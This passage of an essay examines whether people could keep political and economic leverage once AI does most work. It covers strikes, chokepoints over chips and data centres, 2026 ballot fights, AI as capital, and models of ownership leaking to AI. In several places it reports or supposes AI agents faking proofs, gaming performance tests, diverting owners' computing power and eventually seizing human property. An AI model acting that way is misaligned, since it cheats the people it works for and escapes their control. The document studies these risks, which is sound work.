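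Strikes let workers impose costs without a revolution or a war. In December 1936, workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, and stopped much of the company's production for 44 days, until it recognised their union. The governor, Frank Murphy, helped them. He sent in the National Guard to keep the peace but would not order it to clear the plants. If he had, the guardsmen would have had to decide whether to use force against their neighbours.

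The state also had its own reasons to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. A government that needed skilled workers had a motive to build schools, and Kulveit and colleagues think investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later.

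These explanations compete as accounts of particular reforms, but in each of them people won concessions partly because somebody powerful needed their work, taxes or obedience, and that shared element matters for AI.

### Which levers would survive

If AI did nearly all the work, general strikes would lose their force, even if a few indispensable trades could still bargain for themselves.

Conscription would also end if machines did the fighting. Scheve and Stasavage argue that the leverage it gave ordinary families was weakening long before AI, because precise weapons had already made mass armies less useful. A government that fights with drones does not have to draft millions of people, so their families have less of a claim on the rich afterwards.

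The threat of revolt depends on the police and the army being people. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at demonstrators and joined them, and the tsar fell within days. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot harm the part of the population from which it recruits its security forces too much, since those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Automated forces would remove that risk for the government. AI surveillance might also let a government find and break up a protest before it grew large enough to matter. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the one dangerous year in five would never come, so the rich would have no reason to offer either the 20 or the vote.

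Taxes are a less clear case. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue. Rulers with oil money do not need to bargain with taxpayers, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families. A state funded by AI could do the same, and it would lose less by taking away its citizens' rights.

But the evidence on oil is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and, in 2011, reported no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Perhaps new wealth mainly entrenches whatever institutions a country already has. That would be somewhat reassuring for today's democracies, but Norway has always needed Norwegians to staff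 its hospitals, army and oil platforms, and no country has yet had an income that depended on hardly anyone.

Voting is the form of power people are most likely to keep once they are no longer needed as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. Retired people seldom strike, do not serve in the army and pay little tax on wages, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This is evidence that voters can be powerful without being productive. The evidence is limited, though, because pensioners live under institutions that still depend on their children, and a government that stopped counting pensioners' votes would have to contend with everyone else.

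Somebody also has to carry out an election result. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people still vote and politicians still sit in parliament, but AI systems draft the laws, advise on what they mean and apply them. Nobody would have abolished democracy, but the average voter would find it very hard to change anything. In their worse version, the state treats its citizens as a risk to manage.

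They also warn that people could weaken one lever by relying on another. Suppose a government responds to unemployment by paying everyone an income out of taxes on AI. People no longer depend on the labour market, but they depend on the government for everything, and the companies that pay the tax have a strong reason to influence that government. The income may still be worth having, but it would be much safer if people secured it in law, with courts and elections they could rely on, while they could still strike and soldiers could still refuse orders.

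### Levers over AI that nobody has over capital

AI has weak points that capital lacks. Closing a building would not stop people from investing, but a frontier AI model needs particular machines in particular places. A handful of companies train the most capable models. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced chips they use, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which would have been very hard if thousands of manufacturers made them.

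Data centres are also hard to hide. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and they need permits, water, cooling equipment and a connection to the grid. An inspector can count the chips in them, and an operator can cut the power. Developers can retrain a model whose aims they dislike, although they first have to identify those aims.

The law can also target AI more easily than capital. A court can order a named company to stop training a model, and fine or imprison executives who disobey, but it cannot issue an order to capital as a whole.

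The main argument against relying on all this is that models spread. Schneier and Sanders, in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, note that Chinese developers give away smaller and cheaper models, some of which run on personal computers. Once people have copied a model's weights, no government can recall them. Schneier and Sanders conclude that pledges to scale back AI are futile. They would rather tax its profits properly, enforce antitrust law, and make companies pay for the energy they use and the environmental damage they do. They cite Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions built with public computers and hydropower, as proof that AI can be developed for purposes other than profit.

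A reader of Schneier and Sanders's essay objected that free models give everyone hacking tools, and perhaps soon biological weapons, so the abilities themselves are the problem and better incentives will not solve it. The objection is strong where a single user could do great harm. Schneier and Sanders also infer too much from China's success. Open models show that one country cannot keep an ability to itself for long, but a delay may still be useful, and an open model that runs on a laptop must first be trained in a large data centre. China's developers work with their government's endorsement, so an agreement between two governments could cover most of the companies concerned, at least while training at the frontier stays expensive. If training becomes cheap, inspectors will have to check far more places.

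People may also become unwilling to switch AI off while they are still able to. Shutting down a system does little harm when few people depend on it. Once hospitals, banks and power grids run on it, a shutdown would cause the kind of slump that Lindblom described, and ministers would hesitate to order one for the same reason that they hesitate to double the minimum wage. AI could in this way gain the protection that capital already has, even if no machine resisted being shut down.

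Competition for investment adds to the pressure on states. If one refuses a data centre, another may clear a forest for it, as Brandenburg did for Tesla's car factory, and American companies are already building in the Gulf. Reform also takes time. The campaign for a ten-hour day began in the early 1830s and took about two decades to win a law that inspectors could enforce. Mills were still recognisably the same by then, whereas AI systems change greatly within a year.

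### Politics in late 2026

American voters have begun to use the most visible of these levers. In the elections of November 2026, data centres lost 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The votes took place in ten states, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that people were worried about electricity costs and local control. In Texas, the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) adds that the senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is worth a projected $3.3 billion.

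These votes show that ordinary people can obstruct AI companies without going on strike. They are weaker evidence that people will try to control what AI does. A company might win the next vote by bringing its own power plant and paying generous local taxes, without changing the models it trains.

AI companies and their investors had tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give money to candidates. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single national set of rules, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, according to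 *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The spending achieved little. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline," and she lost. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million spent on that candidate, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the networks mostly avoided close races, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested seats in the general election.

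The industry may still have considerable political power, even though some candidates it funded lost. Democrats did well in many places, so Republican candidates with AI money might have lost anyway, and donations to candidates in safe seats may buy access to people who are certain to be in Congress. Lindblom's argument also does not depend on campaign money. If investment in AI is holding up the economy, politicians of both parties will worry about the effects of stopping it.

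Congress has not yet regulated AI, though it has several drafts. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A tougher Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), but it would also override state laws. If Congress adopted the override and the federal rules were weak, people would lose the ability to regulate AI through the states, where they have had the most success.

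The Democrats who won back Congress in November want to regulate AI, but they will need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves but has said he is open to more guardrails. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

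On 12 November, without waiting for Congress, four nonprofit groups filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the complaint relies on the companies' own warnings and on documented cyberattacks by AI systems. Anthropic executive Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

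The groups are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and the development of superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed, and a judge may well doubt that a general consumer law covers these practices. The plaintiffs must also show that the companies harmed them, and they say the harm was having to divert resources from other work.

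If they won, the order would bind five competitors at once, much as the Ten Hours Act bound rival mills, so none would have to fear that the other four would overtake it. But it would not bind developers in China, and the companies would certainly raise that in their defence, as Trump does when he argues for rapid development.

The American and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has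 a new front* (2026). These talks have not yet limited what any company may train.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Even a written agreement might preserve very little of the check that soldiers once placed on governments by refusing orders. The tsar fell because thousands of soldiers would not shoot, but if the rule were only that one officer must approve what the machines do, a government would have only one person to persuade or replace.

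## AI as a form of capital and the question of who owns it

Companies own AI systems and run them for profit, as mill owners did with spindles. A company that spends $10 billion on a data centre to get more than $10 billion back is following Marx's formula M–C–M′. AI may therefore simply be capital that has gained the ability to think and work, in which case comparing it with capital treats one thing as two.

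### Two ways of saying that AI is capital

The claim that AI is a form of capital could mean that AI systems are part of capital, as factory spindles were. This is true of most AI systems, but not all. A family that downloads a free model to plan its meals is not investing in anything, and an army does not expect its targeting software to earn a profit. The claim could also mean that capital and AI are the same thing, which is much harder to defend.

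The British philosopher Nick Land, in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, says the identity of the two is the one question that had guided his interests for twenty years. "Teleological" refers to the end towards which something develops. Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, quotes Land's 1993 claim that what looks like the history of capitalism is really "an invasion from the future" by artificial intelligence. In an essay reposted by the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017), Land describes capital as nothing more than runaway feedback, a process whose results speed it up. He was criticising left-wing writers who wanted to keep accelerating technology but get rid of capitalism, a distinction he called "wholly artificial."

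The Dangerous Maybe, in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, takes Land to mean that capitalism is the process that produces superintelligence, and asks whether this is a definition or a factual claim. If it is a definition, we can't use it to predict what will happen. If it is a factual claim, it is hard to defend, because identical things share all their properties, and in 1850 there was a great deal of capital but no AI. Land could reply that capital and AI are the same thing at different stages, as an acorn and an oak are the same organism. But we know what acorns become because people have watched many of them grow, and nobody has watched capitalism develop to its end.

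A more modest version of the claim doesn't require the future to influence the present. Competition rewards owners who replace workers with machines, so they keep funding research that leads towards AI. This is plausible, but the trend could stop before it reaches AI, and it doesn't give capital a mind while it continues.

McKenzie Wark (2026), in *Lifted AF*, reviews a recent variation on Land's idea, the book *Exocapitalism* (2025) by Marek Poliks and Roberto Alonso Trillo. They compare capital to a germ that can live in any host, and argue that it has moved out of people and into computers. Land finds something thrilling in capital's assault on humanity, whereas they think capital has become indifferent to us. They point to companies that try to avoid the costs of dealing with people and things. For instance, a hotel company can keep the brand, finance and data, and let other firms run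 the hotels.

Wark objects that capital looks like a mystical force acting alone only when popular movements are weak, and that it grows out of conflict between classes. For example, a hotel brand that employs no cleaners directly still depends on their work, and would suffer if they went on strike.

### The owners behind the machines

Marxist writers also connect AI with capital, but their conclusion is nearly the opposite of Land's. They think the machine's supposed power disguises its human owners, whom Land treats as a passing stage in the growth of a machine intelligence. Marx used the word "fetishism" for the mistake of seeing relations between people as properties of things, and Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* applies it to the idea that AI is an unstoppable force.

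The essay names Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta as the owners. Their combined capital investment was $150 billion in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, with $650 billion planned for 2026. The essay also draws on the scholar Kate Crawford, who calls AI "a registry of power." She argues that people who expect AI to save us and people who expect it to destroy us both imagine a brain without a body, and so overlook the mines, data centres and workers. In 2022, for example, OpenAI relied on contract workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence.

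Treating AI as capital that someone owns is a useful correction when a company announces that AI has eliminated a job, since a manager decided to eliminate it. But we cannot predict what an AI system will do just from knowing who owns it. Google DeepMind owned all of the agents that shared a trick for faking mathematical proofs, and the trick did not increase the company's profits.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that developers in an economy devoted to endless growth would train AI to pursue growth as well. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." Their remedies include satisficing, which means aiming for enough of something instead of as much as possible.

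We cannot infer an AI's goal from the economy's goal alone. A company that wants to grow may train its model to be honest because customers will pay for honesty, and a public laboratory with no interest in growth may accidentally reward its model for cheating.

Schneier and Sanders want to separate the technical problems from the economic ones. They imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. She could spend that time listening to patients, or her managers could give her five times as many patients and dismiss four of her colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the incentives. Schneier and Sanders conclude that society can make separate choices about technology and the economy, which it could not do if AI and capital were one thing.

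Their example of flattery is harder to classify, because they call it a technical problem but attribute it to developers' choice to train models that please users. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the problem would remain under a different owner. The doctor might not see the extra patients if she ran the practice herself. But public ownership alone would not solve the problem of flattery, because a publicly owned model would still learn to flatter if its developers trained it on users' ratings.

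### What follows if AI is capital

If AI is capital at a later stage, an argument from capital to AI is a prediction that capital will go on behaving as it has in the past, rather than an analogy between two things. Such a prediction is reliable only while the causes of the past behaviour remain. If a car has never gone faster than 50 miles an hour because its engine was too weak, we can't infer from that how fast its owner will drive it with a new engine.

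Capital's power was limited partly because capital needed workers and no single mind directed it. If AI is capital that works without people and can plan across thousands of firms, it removes both limits, so two centuries of experience with them would not be evidence that they will hold.

The view that AI is a form of capital weakens reassurances based on the precedent of capital more than it weakens warnings based on competition. Rival firms that own AI still have to cut costs and reinvest, so the pressure that made the dye works pollute the river would continue.

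Ownership is one limit on capital's power that might also apply to AI. Capital's gains have always gone to some human, even if they passed through several companies or a pension fund first.

### Whether owners stay in charge

If machines did all the work and capital received all the income, every data centre and robot would still belong to somebody, so people would still receive everything the economy earned. They could live like landlords, contributing nothing themselves while deciding how to spend the income. Very few people might own most of the wealth, as Trammell and Patel expect, but humanity as a whole would remain in charge.

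The AI researcher Beren argued in 2024 that this would not happen by default, even if the change were peaceful and people owned all the capital at the start. His example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures, even in many countries that had no violent revolution.

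Part of the explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways earned more than fields and could multiply faster. A landlord could in theory have bought a share of every new business, but the fastest-growing firms often started with a small loan and then funded their growth from profits, so they had little need for his money. Today's index funds also miss most start-ups, because they hold established companies.

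Owners also struggle to capture all the gains from something new. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that left the farmer with little more than a living. He knew much less about what a factory would earn. Suppose he has two identical sites and two possible tenants, one who could make £100 a year there and one who could make £60, but he can't tell which is which. If he charges a single rent, he does best at £60, which brings in £120, because a rent of £100 would attract only one tenant and bring in £100. The more productive tenant keeps £40 a year and can invest it. Beren expects AI agents to build up wealth of their own in a similar way.

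Even small losses of ownership add up if they continue. If people lose 1 per cent of their share of all wealth to AI systems in each round of investment, they still have 99 per cent of it after one round but only about half after 69. Beren thinks established owners today capture less than half of the value of new growth, so the decline could be much faster.

This calculation assumes that nothing flows back. Suppose people lose a fraction *a* of their share in each round, while taxes or bad investments return a fraction *b* of the AI systems' share. The human share then settles at

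b / (a + b)

If the leak rate *a* is 1 per cent and the tax rate *b* is 4 per cent, people keep 80 per cent of the capital permanently. So a leak does not by itself end human ownership, but people would need the power to keep collecting the tax.

Beren's last reason is that owners have limited control over those who run their businesses. Managers know and care more about a company than an investor who also holds shares in many others. AI managers might also be smarter and faster than investors and better at coordinating with one another, so people could lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

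Investors do sometimes win such conflicts. A reader of Schneier and Sanders's essay recalls that the Dodge brothers, who held a tenth of the Ford Motor Company, sued Henry Ford because he wanted to reinvest profits instead of paying them out. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But the brothers understood the business from their own experience as carmakers, and Ford had said openly what he was doing with the money.

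### What happened to the aristocrats

The aristocrats lost out to other people, so they are a weaker precedent for humans losing out to AI than they first appear. An industrialist could own a mill, sign a contract and leave a fortune to his children, but an AI system can do none of this in its own name. If a start-up run by AI outgrows every existing company, its profits still go to its shareholders. Beren's points about new industries and index funds therefore show that today's owners may lose out to other owners, but humanity loses out only if AI systems can keep some of what they earn.

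Aristocrats also lost power for reasons mostly unrelated to idleness. In Britain, cheap American grain lowered farm rents from the late 1870s, a new estate duty taxed large inheritances from 1894, and in 1911 Parliament removed most of the House of Lords' power to block laws. Voters and politicians brought about much of this, and AI systems cannot vote.

Some landowners did very well. The Grosvenor family's fields west of London became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in Britain. People who own land or energy that AI needs might similarly be able to charge for it for a long time, if the law still protects their claim.

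The aristocrats also had it easier than we might because they could join the winners, whereas people have no comparable way of joining a population of machines. In 1895, for example, the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, whose family's railway fortune helped to restore his palace.

The example of the dukes fits least well if AI systems reliably serve their owners. The equivalent in 1800 would be every engineer and mill manager being devoted to enriching the dukes. Beren sees little direct commercial reason to build agents that act independently of human wishes, but he fears that they will appear by mistake, through malice, or as firms gradually give their systems more freedom. He proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially.

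He does not predict poverty either. With a leak of 1 per cent a round, people would own half of all wealth after 69 rounds. But if total wealth grew by 10 per cent a round, they would still be about 360 times richer than at the start. He expects people to lose control of the economy over decades or centuries, but to keep political power on Earth for longer.

### Whether human property rights would last

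In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the law would keep protecting human owners at all. He accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he objects to several premises they leave unstated. These include that people will remain the main owners of capital, and that everyone, even machines far more capable than us, will respect property claims indefinitely and on any scale. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

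Property is a claim that other people agree to enforce, and they have often stopped enforcing it. When Henry VIII closed the English monasteries between 1536 and 1540, they held perhaps a quarter of the country's cultivated land. The monks had legal title but no army to defend it, and Henry took the land and sold much of it to landowners whose own titles remained secure. Property rights survived as an institution even though one group of owners lost its land.

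Mowshowitz expects something similar if AI systems come to hold most of the wealth and power. They might take what people own while continuing to respect one another's property. Machines that trade with each other would have reason to avoid setting such a precedent if any of them could be the next victim. But the line between humans and machines is at least as easy to draw as the line between monks and other landowners, so a machine could support seizing human property with little risk to its own.

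He also sees a dilemma about whether AI systems should own property. If they can't, they will find it hard to do business, but if they can, they will probably end up with nearly all the capital, because they will be the best investors. He worries much less about inequality among people. He thinks that in such a rich economy a tiny tax would let everyone live in great comfort, but someone would have to be able to collect it.

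### Companies run by AI

For now, the law is an obstacle to AIs owning property. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that an AI agent has no legal status, and even one working through a shell company or a trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) likewise says that an AI could not set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee it, though in theory it might be able to create some other kinds of business entity.

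The same work describes a hypothetical in which the law changes and an AI called Orphan sets up a company, Orphan, Inc., to sell diagnostic software. If the software depends entirely on patents belonging to Parent, the firm responsible for the AI, Parent can claim the value of what the company produces, but to do so it has to know what is happening. Parent would have a much weaker claim if Orphan invented something that did not need the patents.

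*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that an AI which acts as a company's founder should be a legal person, because only objects can have owners. It points out that corporations are legal persons although nobody mistakes them for human beings. But this comparison works against the argument, because corporations also have shareholders. The law can treat something as a person for making contracts and still let people own it.

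*How to Count AIs* proposes a type of company called the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Identifiable people would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The owners would give an AI manager a digital certificate, which the manager could use to authorise other systems to do particular things, such as spend up to $100. A purchase without valid authority would have no legal effect on the company.

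The main purpose of having AI systems run companies is to make the systems accountable. A court can't easily punish a swarm of copies that vanish after a few minutes, but it can fine a company. Since the systems running the company need its money to pay for computing power, they would have a reason to obey the law, whatever their goals, and to keep out other systems that might waste the money or break the law.

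The human owner could take all the assets and close the company. But *How to Count AIs* suggests that if the company was doing well, the owner might prefer to pay the AI managers a salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. That salary is a leak of the kind Beren describes. If AI managers could save it, and owners had to compete for the best managers, AI systems could acquire a growing share of wealth without theft.

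The proposal's defenders reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. They also say people will still be able to vote for limits on what A-corps do. This is reasonable while elections can change policy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the power to change it by voting.

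### When AI agents divert their owners' computing power

Owners can also lose the use of their property while keeping the title to it. In Pinter's model, people own every firm and receive all the wages and profits. Each firm has a fixed amount of computing capacity, A, which an AI agent allocates. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without producing working software. Its objective includes both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task, and the owner can't enforce how it divides the capacity.

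If the agent diverts anything, it does so until one more unit of computing is worth the same to it in either use:

m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

On the left-hand side, Y is total output, γ measures how strongly output depends on useful computing, and γY/a is the profit from one more unit of useful computing. The fraction of profit that the firm can expect to keep, after allowing for a possible disaster, is m. The right-hand side is the gain in score from diverting one more unit, which shrinks as b grows. Here ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ affects how quickly the gain shrinks.

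Prices, specifically wages, limit how much computing power the agents divert. If agents throughout the software industry divert more, engineers have less to work with, so firms want fewer of them, and wages fall until firms are willing to employ them all again. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable. Because the agents care about profit to some extent, they then have less reason to divert still more. Workers bear part of the cost because their pay falls.

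Diversion may also endanger everyone, for example if agents attack other firms' systems. Pinter cites the hacking incident of July 2026 that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the model, the probability of a common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is total diversion and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If the loss happens, only a fraction ρ of output survives, so m = 1 − q + ρq. The loss leaves the agents' scores untouched, so a higher risk leads them to divert more, which raises the risk further.

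In Pinter's main illustration, the common loss would destroy 99 per cent of output, and three different levels of diversion are consistent with what the agents expect. The other figures in the table follow from the same assumptions.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of the common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any loss (100 = no diversion) | 99 | 92 | 66 |
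| Profit from one more useful unit (1 = no diversion) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| The same profit, allowing for the loss | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Scarcity makes useful computing about five times as profitable in the last column as in the first. Without the risk, that would be a strong incentive to return to useful work. But an agent that expects the loss to wipe out nearly all of the profit values that profit at only 0.12, which makes it worthwhile to divert most of the capacity.

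Which outcome occurs depends on what agents expect of one another. If each expects the others to divert little, disaster looks unlikely, profit is worth pursuing, and they do divert little. If each expects the others to divert a lot, profit looks hardly worth having, and they divert a lot. The middle outcome is unstable, because a slightly higher or lower expectation leads agents away from it. Pinter proves that only one outcome is possible if

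ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / [4(1 − γ)] < 1

In the illustration, the left-hand side is about 1.7. Making diversion less dangerous, or the loss less severe, would bring it down.

The feedback from risk to diversion disappears if the loss reduces the agents' scores in the same proportion as profits. This gives some support to the idea behind A-corps, since an AI that held assets in the human economy would have something to lose if that economy collapsed. But the assets would have to matter to it at least as much as what it gained from the unauthorised task.

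Owners in the model may also buy too much AI, because each ignores the small amount by which their purchase raises the risk for everyone. In one example, they install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people overall. Moving a little money from computing power to checking the agents' work makes people better off. The result can change when there are two industries, because expanding one may make useful work in the other more profitable and so reduce diversion there.

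Putting many firms' agents under one AI controller could help, because the controller would account for the danger that diversion poses to all of its firms. It could also harm, because the controller would account for the fact that diversion lowers the wages those firms pay.

To get plausible numbers, Pinter asked four language models for three assessments each. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of computing power, that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, and that only one outcome is possible. But the low diversion comes largely from the language models' own answers, so the estimates are closer to AI systems' opinions on how far to trust AI systems than to a measurement. Two of the 36 more detailed scenarios they supplied imply a chance of loss of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter suggests estimating the paper's model from data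 on how much computing power agents divert, but firms would first have to find a way to detect the diversion.
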